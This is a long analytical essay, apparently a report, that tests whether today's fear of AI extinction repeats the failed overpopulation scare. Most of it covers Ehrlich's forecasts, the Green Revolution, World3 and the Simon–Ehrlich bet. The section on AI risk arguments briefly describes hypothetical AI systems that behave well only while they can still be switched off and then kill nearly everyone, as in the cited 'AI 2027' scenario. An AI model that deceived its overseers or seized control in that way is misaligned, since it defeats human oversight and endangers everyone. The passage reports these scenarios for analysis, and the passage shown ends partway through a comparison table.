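# Fears of Advanced Technology and Past Panics: What the Comparison with Overpopulation Shows

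## The argument that today's fear of AI repeats old panics

Some researchers, including people who build the most capable AI systems, warn of runaway AI, the danger that such systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Critics often respond by pointing to past predictions of disaster that failed. In the 1960s and 1970s, prominent scientists predicted that population growth would soon cause enormous famines, and preachers had predicted the end of the world for many centuries before that. The critics infer that the fear of AI will also prove unfounded. In this report, "the comparison argument" means the argument that a present fear is probably unfounded because it resembles past fears that proved unfounded.

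Archie McKenzie made a short version of this argument in *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), a guest post for Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old alarms over new technology. McKenzie was a computer science student at Princeton, according to his Big Think profile. He opened with the sentence "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", which a reader in 2023 might have attributed to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, then revealed that the biologist Paul Ehrlich had said it more than fifty years earlier. He also compared Ehrlich's claim that most victims of history's greatest cataclysm had already been born with Yudkowsky's remark that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. McKenzie attributed the resemblance to evolution, which he thought had left people prone to see doom where there is none, whether in religious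 end-times, famines or runaway machines.

Ehrlich taught at Stanford and became famous with *The Population Bomb* (1968), which opened with the claim that the battle to feed humanity was already over. *America's worst public intellectual, RIP*, published by Faster, Please!, counts some 20 appearances on *The Tonight Show* between 1968 and 1981. The sentence that McKenzie borrowed comes from a 1970 CBS broadcast. The global famines Ehrlich forecast did not come. He died in March 2026, aged 93, and his standing is still disputed. The journal of the US National Academy of Sciences remembered him as a "visionary", which disgusted Demsas (2026), who objected in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that the vision had included forced sterilisation in India. A hostile piece in RealClearMarkets (2026), published after his death, complained that he ignored his deadlines when they passed and moved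 on from mass starvation to climate catastrophe and the loss of biodiversity.

Yudkowsky is self-taught and founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He was at first optimistic about the technology, but in March 2023 he wrote in *Time* that building a superhumanly intelligent AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. His book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the institute's president, was published in 2025 and became a bestseller.

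People with this fear say that AI systems grow more capable with each generation and that nothing obvious stops them at the human level. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that if GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, then some later model will be more intelligent than people. The makers of such a system may fail to give it the goals they intended, and it could then kill people without hating them. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, illustrates this with the stock example of the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined machine that pursues paperclip production so single-mindedly that people become an obstacle or a raw material. A capable system might also behave well only while people could still switch it off. This happens in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that Alexander co-wrote and that Pinker (2026) quotes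 with incredulity in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* In one of its endings, an AI that appears safe brings cures and prosperity, covers the land with factories and solar panels, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Some of the people who voice the fear work on the systems themselves. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that he was worried by signs that his company's newest model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool.

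### Who makes the argument now

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who was leaving Anthropic, posted that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later, *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an Issues & Insights editorial, quoted him above one prediction by the climate activist Greta Thunberg and another by Ehrlich. It told readers not to worry because they had already heard too many such forecasts.

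The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, published a longer list the following week. It runs from interwar fears that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, through Cold War predictions of nuclear war, to this century's alarm over terrorism. Mueller criticises the habit of alarmism, and he also objects to the way the new warnings are framed, because someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance can claim to have been 90 per cent right if nothing happens.

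Others have a policy in view. Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with modifications, can deal with the dangers of AI, and that neither industry self-regulation nor a comprehensive new regime is a good substitute. Ben Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, invokes Ehrlich to attack the authority of numerical forecasts in politics. These writers have different aims, and some would dislike each other's conclusions. Anyone who thinks the fear of extinction is leading the public astray, in whatever direction, can use the comparison.

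### Four claims and two conclusions

Part of the argument's force comes from running several claims together. McKenzie's essay contains four, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The cases are alike. McKenzie calls Ehrlich and Yudkowsky fatalists and points out that both keep company with academics and present themselves as rational and scientific. This is a likeness of tone and social position. A likeness that supports a forecast has to lie in whatever decides whether the predicted harm arrives, such as the mechanism behind it and the means people have of stopping it.

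2. Past alarms were false. Here McKenzie relies on one case, the famines that did not happen, with a glance at religious prophecy. Testing the claim takes a wider record, one that includes warnings that came true.

3. The fears share psychological roots. This is a claim about why people believe in catastrophe, and it raises two separate matters: whether the evolutionary story is correct, and whether a correct story would show that the belief is mistaken.

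4. Acting on such fears does harm. McKenzie blames the adoption of Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. He predicts that a pause in AI training, which an open letter had just demanded, would cost the lives of patients who would otherwise have had drugs discovered with the help of AI.

The first two claims depend on each other. A record of failed prophecies is relevant to AI only to the extent that warnings about AI resemble them, and even a perfect resemblance to Ehrlich's warnings would mean little if Ehrlich had been right. The fourth claim is independent of the others. India's sterilisation campaign would have been an atrocity whether or not famine was coming, so its cruelty is a good reason to be careful about remedies but isn't evidence about whether a danger is real. McKenzie also objects directly to Yudkowsky's view of the technology,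 arguing for instance that chess is a poor model of the real world. The strength of these objections doesn't depend on the comparison with Ehrlich.

The argument can lead to a strong or a weak conclusion. The strong conclusion is that the danger is not real. McKenzie draws it when he writes that history "will prove Yudkowsky just as wrong as Ehrlich". The weak conclusion is that people should be more sceptical of the new warning than they would be if the old ones had never been made. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) is closer to the weak conclusion, at least in principle. It places nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and AI in a single pattern of popular belief, but it also says that each prediction has its own internal reasoning, which readers should judge apart from the pattern.

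The weak conclusion is far from the strong one. Suppose a reader who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent learns about Ehrlich and lowers her estimate to 4 per cent. She has fully accepted the weak conclusion, but she still sees a risk far greater than anyone would tolerate in an airliner. To reach the strong conclusion, she would need a reason to lower her estimate almost to zero, and "people have been wrong before" is not obviously such a reason.

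### False alarms, missed warnings and how to count them

Testing the second claim requires four terms. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted on it, as when a smoke detector goes off over burnt toast. The condition that nobody acted matters because a correct alarm can also end without harm. If a pan had been on fire and a neighbour had put it out, the flat would look much the same the next morning. A missed warning is a correct warning that people ignored or acted on too late, as when a mechanic tells a driver that his brake pads are worn and the brakes fail because he put off the repair.

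A reference class is the set of past cases that someone compares a new case with to estimate how likely an outcome is. An insurer can group a 19-year-old driver who has never had an accident with other 19-year-olds or with other accident-free drivers, and will arrive at different prices. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that turned out a given way. If the smoke detectors in a block of flats went off 200 times last year and four of those alarms were for fires, the base rate of fire is 2 per cent.

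Critics of the AI warnings disagree about which past fears were false alarms. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis, a technology policy specialist at a Washington think tank, lists the population bomb, peak oil and other forgotten catastrophes, and uses the list to argue against new norms and regulation for AI. But he leaves out nuclear war, and writes that nuclear weapons are the only technology ever built with the potential for existential catastrophe. Mueller counts the fear of nuclear war among the failed predictions.

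Mueller's own account of why the war never came makes his choice harder to defend. He quotes with approval a newspaper editorial's claim that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint prevented nuclear war, the warnings about it were not false alarms in the sense above.

### Why the word "panic" is not evidence

Most of these writers call the fear of AI a panic, or quote others who do. "Panic" usually means a widespread fear out of proportion to the danger, so nobody can know that a fear is a panic without some idea of how large the danger is.

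The sociological term "moral panic" also includes disproportion in its meaning. On the definition used in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026), the public outrage in a moral panic "far exceeds objective harms". Stanley Cohen made the term famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the British reaction to seaside fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In the sequence he described, as Luccioni and LaCroix summarise it, a fairly minor incident attracts sensational coverage, politicians and other public figures condemn the people involved as a threat to society's values, experts offer diagnoses, and the authorities respond with punishment, surveillance or new laws that often outlast the excitement.

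Long before today's fear of AI, sociologists had trouble judging whether public alarm was disproportionate. In 1978 Stuart Hall and colleagues argued in *Policing the Crisis* that British alarm about mugging was a moral panic. P. A. J. Waddington replied in "Mugging as a Moral Panic" (1986) that they had not shown the reaction to be excessive, because they had no standard for what reaction a given amount of street crime would justify. He thought the concept of moral panic was polemical rather than analytical. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda defended it in *Moral Panics* (1994), arguing that evidence can sometimes show a reaction to be disproportionate. In their account, campaigners may cite figures far above the true ones, fear a harm that turns out not to exist, ignore a more damaging problem, or grow more alarmed while the problem stays the same size.

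That seems a good answer for mugging, where there are crimes to count. It helps much less with a future catastrophe that would happen at most once. Estimates of this danger vary enormously. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports a 2023 study in which a group of experienced forecasters and other experts put the probability of human extinction through AI by the end of the century at 0.38 per cent. Alexander has put it between one in five and one in three. His upper figure is almost ninety times the forecasters', though he gave no date, so the two are not quite comparable. Much of the present alarm may well be excessive if the probability is 0.38 per cent, but the alarm is surely too mild if the probability is one in three. Whether the fear is a panic therefore depends on which estimate is nearer the truth, which is still in dispute.

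A critic who uses "panic" as a premise therefore assumes what they set out to show. Lewis presents AI as the latest in a series of panics and declares all of them mistaken, although the AI case is still unresolved. In a 2023 essay for his firm a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen claims that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, and he credits Pessimists Archive with documenting the pattern. His list includes cars, which now kill more than a million people a year. Those deaths do not prove the car's early critics right, but anyone who wants to call their fears a panic must first compare them with what happened.

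Luccioni and LaCroix use the term more carefully and for a different purpose. They think that talk of extinction helps AI companies, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be powerful and therefore valuable, and that it draws attention away from the harms AI systems cause now. They also note that AI doesn't fit Cohen's model well, since the alarm comes largely from industry leaders and is directed at a technology rather than a marginal group of people. As evidence of disproportion, they cite research on AI companions, where early fears of social isolation have often proved exaggerated. This is the right kind of evidence because it compares a fear with a measured outcome, but it concerns loneliness, and no comparable measurement exists for extinction.

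## What the overpopulation warning predicted and what happened

The theory behind Ehrlich's warning goes back to Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. Malthus argued that population grows by multiplication while food grows only by addition, so there will eventually be too little food for everyone unless people have fewer children.

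Suppose a country has 10 million people and grows enough food for 20 million. Every 25 years, its population doubles and its farmers add enough food for another 10 million.

| Year | People (millions) | People the harvest can feed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 25 | 20 | 30 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 75 | 80 | 50 |

The surplus would be gone after 50 years, and by year 75 the country would have 30 million people it couldn't feed. In practice, hunger and disease would kill many of them before the population got that high. Bauch explains in *The Bomb That Never Went Off* that Malthus expected populations to move in cycles, growing until they reached the limit of their food supply and then shrinking through famine and epidemic. Even if the first harvest could feed 80 million people, the country would still run short before year 100.

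This conclusion assumes that people go on having large families and that farmers add the same amount of food in every period, so output grows by a smaller percentage each time (50 per cent in the first 25 years of the example, 33 per cent in the next 25, then 25 per cent). Neither assumption held for long in Malthus's own country. English crop yields roughly doubled between 1700 and 1900, according to Bauch. That would not have been enough by itself, but railways and steamships also brought in food from abroad, which Britain paid for with money from its factories.

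### The dated predictions in *The Population Bomb*

*The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) predicted when the famine would come and supported the prediction with recent figures. By Ehrlich's estimate, the human population had once doubled about every thousand years and was now doubling every 37. He blamed the acceleration mainly on medicine and public health, which had cut deaths in poor countries while families stayed large. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, annual deaths fell from 22 per 1,000 people in 1945 to 10 in 1954, largely because the insecticide DDT killed the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In 1966 the world gained 70 million people but grew no more food than the year before, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. Ehrlich reasoned that either births would fall or deaths would rise, and he thought it was too late to prevent a large rise in deaths.

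In the prologue to the first edition, Ehrlich wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" whatever crash programmes anyone began, and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". He was slightly less definite in later chapters. He expected large famines in the next decade or so, admitted that their scale was hard to guess, and wrote that the next nine years would "probably tell the story".

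Later quotations often blur these dates. In a revised edition, Ehrlich extended the period of the famines from the 1970s to "the 1970s and 1980s", and Bauch quotes that wording as the book's original opening. Bauch also attributes to Ehrlich the claim that India couldn't possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980, but Ehrlich was quoting Raymond Ewell, an expert on Indian food. Ehrlich did endorse the claim, and added that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever". By Bauch's account, India became self-sufficient some time in the 1970s.

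The most lurid passages in the book are three scenarios for the following fifteen years, which Ehrlich described as "just possibilities, not predictions". In one, fallout from Chinese nuclear weapons kills more than 100 million Americans. In another, a general nuclear war leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. In the third, which he called cheerful, perhaps half a billion people still starve. It would be unfair to judge these scenarios as forecasts, but the prologue predicts famine unconditionally, with no such disclaimer. In *The End of Affluence* (1974), which Bauch quotes, Ehrlich was still writing of a situation that could lead to the starvation of a billion people or more.

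### Hunger after 1968

The death rate is the cleanest test, since Ehrlich said that nothing could stop it from rising. About 4 billion people were alive in the mid-1970s. If 200 million of them had starved over ten years, on top of the usual deaths, that would have added 20 million deaths a year, or 5 per 1,000 people, and raised a death rate of 12 per 1,000 to 17. Instead, the rate fell from 13 per 1,000 in 1965–74 to 10 per 1,000 in 1985–90, according to Wikipedia's article on *The Population Bomb*.

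The longer record supports the same conclusion. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, a hostile obituary, collects these figures.

| Measure | Around 1968 | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.5 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Deaths per 1,000 people per year | 12 | 8 (2023) |
| Life expectancy at birth | 57 years | 73 years (2023) |
| Undernourished share | 37% (1969–71) | 8.2% (2024) |

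Reason also reports that the calories available per person have grown by more than a third since the 1960s. Life expectancy is a better guide to survival than the death rates in the table, because a country full of young people has a low death rate even if its health care is poor. The table's 37 per cent figure for undernourishment covers only developing countries, while the 8.2 per cent is an estimate by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) for the whole world. Counting only developing countries would bring the recent figure to roughly 10 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

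Famines did occur. When Ehrlich's book came out, war and blockade were already starving Biafra, a breakaway region of Nigeria, and probably killed a million people or more. Famines struck Ethiopia, the Sahel, Bangladesh and Cambodia in the 1970s. Another in Ethiopia in 1983–85 killed between 400,000 and a million people. North Korea's famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand, and Somalia's in 2011 killed about a quarter of a million. Our World in Data, a research site, puts the total for the 1970s in the low millions. That is around a hundredth of what Ehrlich predicted, and lower than the toll of the 1960s, which includes part of China's Great Leap Forward famine. No decade since has come close to his figure.

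Most of these famines also had causes that Malthus's model doesn't contain. In Cambodia the Khmer Rouge government emptied the cities and took the rice, and in Ethiopia civil war made the drought of the 1980s far deadlier. The economist Amartya Sen found in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, when it suffered a famine, than in the years around it. Floods had put farm labourers out of work, rice prices soared, and the labourers could no longer afford to eat. The World Hunger Education Service, in *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* (2026), praises Ehrlich for drawing attention to the reality of famine, but his explanation of famine fits these cases badly.

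According to Wikipedia's article, Ehrlich suggested in 2009 that hunger had killed between 200 and 300 million people since 1968. That is about 5 to 7.5 million deaths a year, most of them presumably from the everyday malnutrition that weakens children until an infection kills them. These deaths are reasonable to count, and they are a reason not to describe the past half-century as a time of plenty. But Ehrlich had predicted a sharp rise in deaths within ten years. In 1968 he cited an estimate that 3.5 million people would starve that year, in a world of 3.5 billion. Fifty years later, a historian writing in The Conversation put deaths from malnutrition among young children at about 8,500 a day, or 3.1 million a year, in a world with more than twice as many people. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, but they show no sign of the surge Ehrlich expected.

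### Why food kept up with people

Ehrlich was right about population growth in the 1970s. If the 1968 population of 3.5 billion had doubled every 37 years, it would have reached about 4.4 billion in 1980, which matches the actual figure. Falling birth rates therefore cannot be the main reason the great famine he predicted did not happen that decade, and his mistake was about food.

Harvests grew because of the Green Revolution, the spread of new varieties of wheat and rice together with the fertiliser and irrigation they needed. Traditional wheat is tall, and a lot of fertiliser makes its ears so heavy that the stalks fall over. The American agronomist Norman Borlaug, working in Mexico, bred short wheat with stems stiff enough to hold up the extra grain. Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines did something similar for rice. India's wheat harvest grew from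 about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. By FAO figures, world cereal production more than tripled between 1961 and 2020, while the land used to grow it increased by less than a fifth and the population grew about two and a half times.

Ehrlich discussed all this over several pages. He thought new grain varieties had more potential to reduce the coming famines than any other programme, and he wrote that under good conditions they could at least double yields. He quoted Lester Brown, an American agricultural official who was enthusiastic about them and estimated that farmers had planted 16 million acres in 1967–68. Ehrlich then listed the obstacles. Poor farmers lacked credit and irrigation, and an untested variety planted across a whole region might fall to an unknown disease. He concluded that it would be wise to plan on the more pessimistic estimates. He was also sceptical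 about desalinating seawater for the Nevada desert and farming the open ocean, and he was right that neither would help in time, but he gave too little weight to the evidence in his own book that the new grains would prove his forecast wrong.

Birth rates mattered more in later decades. Women had about five children on average in the late 1960s and have about 2.3 now, according to UN estimates. Ehrlich mocked people who took falling birth rates as a sign that the population explosion was ending. He compared them to someone who sees the temperature rise from five below zero to three below on 22 December and concludes that spring is near. Bauch points out that the world's population growth rate was peaking at about the time Ehrlich made this comparison.

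Ehrlich knew why births had fallen in rich countries. Once families leave the land, children cost more and parents need their labour less, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. He doubted that it would reach poor countries in time. Wikipedia's article describes a shouting match over this at a conference. The biologist Barry Commoner argued that people who became less poor would have fewer children without any population policy, and Ehrlich answered that the situation was too serious to wait. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reports that Ehrlich later attributed the fall in births to schooling, jobs for women, contraception and the rising cost of large families, an explanation that seems much closer to Commoner's. If the world population had kept doubling every 37 years, it would be about 10.4 billion today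 instead of 8.3 billion. The UN now expects it to peak at just over 10 billion around 2080, according to Reason.

Third, Malthus's arithmetic leaves out prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises and mining companies can profit from digging poorer ores. Scrap dealers collect more old pipes, and manufacturers look for substitutes, as telephone companies did when they replaced copper wire with glass fibre. Demand for copper drops, supply grows and the price comes down again. Similarly, high food prices give farmers a reason to plant more and buy fertiliser. The economist Julian Simon built his philosophy on this mechanism. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), as RealClearMarkets summarises it, he argued that human imagination was the only limit to growth.

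Prices have limits as a remedy, however. They ration food to those who can pay, which is why the labourers in Bangladesh starved. And nobody pays a price for most damage to the atmosphere or the oceans unless a government imposes one, so people see no rise in price as they use these up.

### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), which critics often mention together with Ehrlich's book, made a different kind of claim. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an association of business people, officials and scientists. They used a computer model called World3, which simulates five quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, food, industrial output, pollution and the stock of resources such as metals and fossil fuels.

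Each quantity in World3 affects the others. Factories supply the machinery and fertiliser that raise harvests, and larger harvests support more people, who want more factories. But factories also use up ores and cause pollution, which eventually damages crops and health. As the best ores run out, industry has to spend more of its capital on extraction and has less left to replace its machines. Output then falls, followed by harvests and population. Pollution does its harm years after its release, and a growing population can't stop growing at once. As a result, population and industry in many runs overshoot the level that the planet can support and then collapse.

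Each run of World3 shows what would happen under certain assumptions, rather than forecasting what will happen. In the standard run, people carry on as they did in the twentieth century, growth stops some decades into the twenty-first, and collapse follows. With double the stock of resources, industry grows for longer and pollution causes the collapse. In other runs, people limit both births and industrial growth early enough to avoid collapse. The team presented the results as general patterns of behaviour and said the dates were not exact. None of the main runs has a collapse before 2000, although Reason describes the book as projecting "imminent" economic collapse.

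The economist William Nordhaus, among others, objected that models like World3 left out prices and most technological progress, which had kept Malthus's predictions from coming true. Later data have fit World3 better than its reputation suggests. Graham Turner of Australia's national science agency found in 2008 that thirty years of data were close to the standard run. Gaya Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) found the best fit with two other runs, one with doubled resources and one with very rapid technological progress. In both, growth stops fairly soon, but only the first ends in a steep collapse. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model to fit recent data, and it still produced overshoot and collapse, with most of the peaks somewhat higher and later.

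This is weaker support than it sounds. Until about 2020 the main runs look much alike, since population and industry mostly grow in all of them. A model can match fifty years of growth and still be wrong about the collapse. The standard run has been neither refuted nor confirmed, so it is too early to list it among the failed predictions of doom.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The bet between Simon and Ehrlich is probably the most famous test of these ideas. Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive, and let the other side choose which ones. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay it. Simon could win at most $1,000, because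 prices can't fall below zero, but there was no limit to what he might lose.

The world gained more than 800 million people over the decade, and all five metals became cheaper. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, so the basket was then worth $423.93 in 1980 dollars. According to Bauch, Ehrlich immediately argued in print that the bet had measured the wrong thing. Metal prices are a poor measure of famine or the state of the environment, although Ehrlich had chosen the metals himself.

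Simon was also lucky in his dates. RealClearMarkets, which is unsympathetic to Ehrlich, concedes that commodity prices were near a peak in 1980 and that Ehrlich would have done much better with a bet starting in 1970. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet for ten-year periods going back to 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about six times in ten.

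That means a single ten-year bet is poor evidence for either man's theory. It doesn't show that the metals were steadily running out, because a price can rise in most decades and still end the century no higher than it began if the falls are steeper than the rises. The harvests are better evidence for Simon's case than the bet he won.

### Did scientists share the fear?

Defenders of AI warnings often say that experts support these warnings, which was never true of the preachers who named a date for the end of the world. If experts also supported the overpopulation warning, expert support is less useful for telling true warnings from false ones.

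Many scientists also warned about population growth. In 1992 the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society warned in a joint statement that if population grew as predicted and people didn't change their behavior, science and technology might be unable to prevent irreversible environmental damage or continued poverty for much of the world. The following year, after a meeting in New Delhi, 58 national academies called for zero population growth within the lifetime of their members' children. The African Academy of Sciences declined to sign and described population as an important resource for Africa's development. The famines Ehrlich forecast had been due more than a decade before these statements, but many academies were still concerned about population growth after his forecast failed.

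The academies' claims were much weaker than Ehrlich's. They named no year in which hundreds of millions would die, and their warning about technology was conditional. They did not side with him in 1968 either. Ehrlich complained that the National Academy's population committee did little but study the problem, and he mocked its view that zero growth had little support as a goal of current policy, though he reported that its chairman privately agreed with the committee's critics almost completely. He also noted that officials in the US Department of Agriculture had recently moved from pessimism to "limited optimism" about food because of good weather and the new grain varieties. In 1986, a panel of the National Academy's research council reviewed the economics of population. It concluded that slower population growth would help most developing countries, but doubted that growth would exhaust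 the world's resources.

*The Population Bomb* was closer to a campaign pamphlet than a scientific assessment. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Ehrlich, a butterfly specialist, and his wife Anne wrote the first draft in about three weeks from his lecture notes, and that no major newspaper reviewed the book for four months. It became famous after he appeared on *The Tonight Show* in February 1970.

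Expert support does help distinguish between warnings to some extent, if one asks which experts gave it and what exactly they supported. Many scientists agreed that rapid population growth was a serious problem. Far fewer agreed that mass famine in the 1970s was unavoidable, and some of the people who knew most about farming were already growing more hopeful. A critic can fairly cite the academies to show that eminent scientists may support a broad worry that later events count against. But the academies' support is much weaker evidence that there was ever a scientific consensus behind the failed forecast of mass famine.

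### Was the famine averted?

Whether the fear of famine was a false alarm depends on what would have happened if nobody had acted on it, which is not obvious. India was seriously short of food in 1965 and 1966. It relied on American grain and then on new wheat varieties, and people supplied both because they feared mass hunger. According to The Conversation, governments also worried during the Cold War that poverty caused by population growth would lead to communism. Without these efforts, there might well have been a famine on roughly the scale people feared.

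Ehrlich's book doesn't deserve the credit, because plant breeders had begun their work in Mexico in the 1940s, and India bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966, two years before he published. Older warnings have a better claim, and the geographer Pierre Desrochers describes *The Population Bomb* as only the latest in a long line of books, reports and pamphlets on the subject. Ehrlich also recommended something quite different from what worked. In his optimistic scenario, the United States announces that it will no longer send food to India, Egypt and other countries it considers beyond hope.

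Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions would starve in spite of any crash programme, so his forecast was wrong even if a crash programme saved them. The broader warning, that poor countries would go hungry unless somebody raised harvests or lowered births, may still count as an averted catastrophe.

The book's actual effects are harder to measure. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), published in *Nature*, says the book helped make contraception available worldwide and advanced women's control over their own fertility. It also says that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilisation in India and China's one-child policy. Bauch thinks that coercive programmes like these had little effect on population, because fertility was already beginning to fall for other reasons. The Conversation cites research suggesting that slower population growth contributed to China's economic boom. Ehrlich had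 concluded that even if he was wrong, people would still be "better fed, better housed, and happier" thanks to the effort.

Ehrlich later defended the book mostly by arguing that the disaster had been postponed. *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009) maintained that the book's basic message was even more important than it had been forty years earlier. The Ehrlichs called the book's scenarios a tactical error, but thought its most serious flaw was that it had been too optimistic. Population Connection (2026), the magazine of the group he co-founded, quotes him making the same defence, that humanity hadn't solved the population problem but had "financed it with a credit card issued by the atmosphere".

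Ehrlich wasn't alone in thinking that the Green Revolution had only postponed the problem. When Borlaug accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said that it had given humanity a breathing space of about three decades, and that its success would be short-lived unless people also curbed "the frightening power of human reproduction". The three decades ended in 2000 without a global famine, partly because births had fallen. Still, modern farming depends on fossil fuels and synthetic fertiliser, and carbon dioxide has accumulated in the atmosphere, so the argument that the harm was only postponed has some merit as a claim about the climate. It doesn't defend the 1968 forecast, because Ehrlich had predicted starvation within a decade.

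People disagree about how much of the environmental damage comes from population. In 1971 Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren proposed the formula I = P × A × T, where I is damage to the environment, P is population, A is consumption per person and T is the damage done by each unit of consumption. The *Nature* obituary objects that A is total consumption C divided by P, so P cancels out and leaves I = C × T.

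The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A village of 100 people who each burn 2 tonnes of wood burns 200 tonnes in total. Writing "200 tonnes" removes the number of villagers from the formula, but ten more villagers with the same habits would still burn another 20 tonnes. But the formula can't show that population is the factor to change. The Conversation makes the better criticism that reducing population alone would not be enough.

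Commentators still disagreed about Ehrlich after his death. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t* (2026) called him a false prophet and a crank, and the Washington Free Beacon's *Insect-ifying Humanity* (2026) described the episode as a postwar moral panic. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, wrote sympathetically of him as a man who believed scientists had a duty to speak out. The *Nature* obituary took a position between these views and concluded that his emphasis on population had not proved justified.

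The tribute to Ehrlich in the US National Academy's journal mentioned critics of his "failed predictions" and put the phrase in quotation marks, which annoyed Demsas. According to RealClearMarkets, *The New York Times* called the predictions "premature". That seems too kind, because Ehrlich specified a decade and a death toll, whereas a prediction without a date can always be called premature. Demsas thinks he was wrong about everything but gives him credit for being so specific.

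## How closely the fear of AI resembles the fear of overpopulation

The famine Ehrlich predicted didn't come, mainly because harvests grew faster than he expected. The fear of AI has a good deal in common with the fear of overpopulation, but his failure counts against the warnings about AI only if they share the fault that made his forecast wrong.

### When a likeness supports a conclusion

Suppose Anna's car breaks down because its timing belt snapped after 90,000 miles. Her brother drives the same model in the same colour, with about the same mileage. He has reason to worry about his own belt because the engine and mileage are similar, but the colour is irrelevant. If he then learns that the maker had replaced the belt with a chain before building his car, he can stop worrying about a snapped belt, however similar the cars are otherwise.

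The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of this kind of argument in 1921. The positive analogy is the list of known similarities between two cases, and the negative analogy is the list of known differences. The neutral analogy is everything true of the first case that nobody has yet established for the second. The conclusion comes from the neutral analogy, since Anna's belt has snapped and her brother's may or may not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that such an argument in science needs observable similarities, a causal link in the known case between those similarities and the outcome, and no known difference that breaks the link. The chain in the brother's engine is such a difference.

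Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks the demand for a causal link is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, and suggested that pointed metal, which attracted the electricity, would also attract lightning. He knew of no cause linking the twelve shared properties to this one, but they occurred together so regularly that his guess was reasonable. In his book *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Bartha asks anyone arguing by analogy to explain how the shared features bear on the outcome in the known case, whether causally or in some other way. They must also have reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case and that no critical difference rules it out.

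Similarities between two cases support a conclusion only if they are connected to it in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", and swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent lines gather in groups. The two cases also don't have to look alike. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding among different things. The comparison argument can therefore hold even though wheat has little in common with computer chips.

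In that argument, the known outcome is that the famine did not arrive. Ehrlich was wrong because he decided not to count on the new grains, though he knew about them. Anyone who made the same assumption about harvests would have been just as wrong, however cheerful or little known they were. A critic therefore needs to show that people who warn about AI are also discounting some response that will arrive in time. The critic could instead follow Franklin and claim that confident prophets of disaster are usually wrong, whatever the reason, but that would require evidence from many prophets, not just Ehrlich.

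### The two fears side by side

| Feature | Overpopulation (1968) | AI | Does it bear on truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Population doubles every 37 years | Length of task that AI can complete doubles within months | Yes, if the harm depends on continued growth |
| Mechanism | Too little food, as in many earlier famines | Systems with the wrong goals overpower people, which has never happened | Yes |
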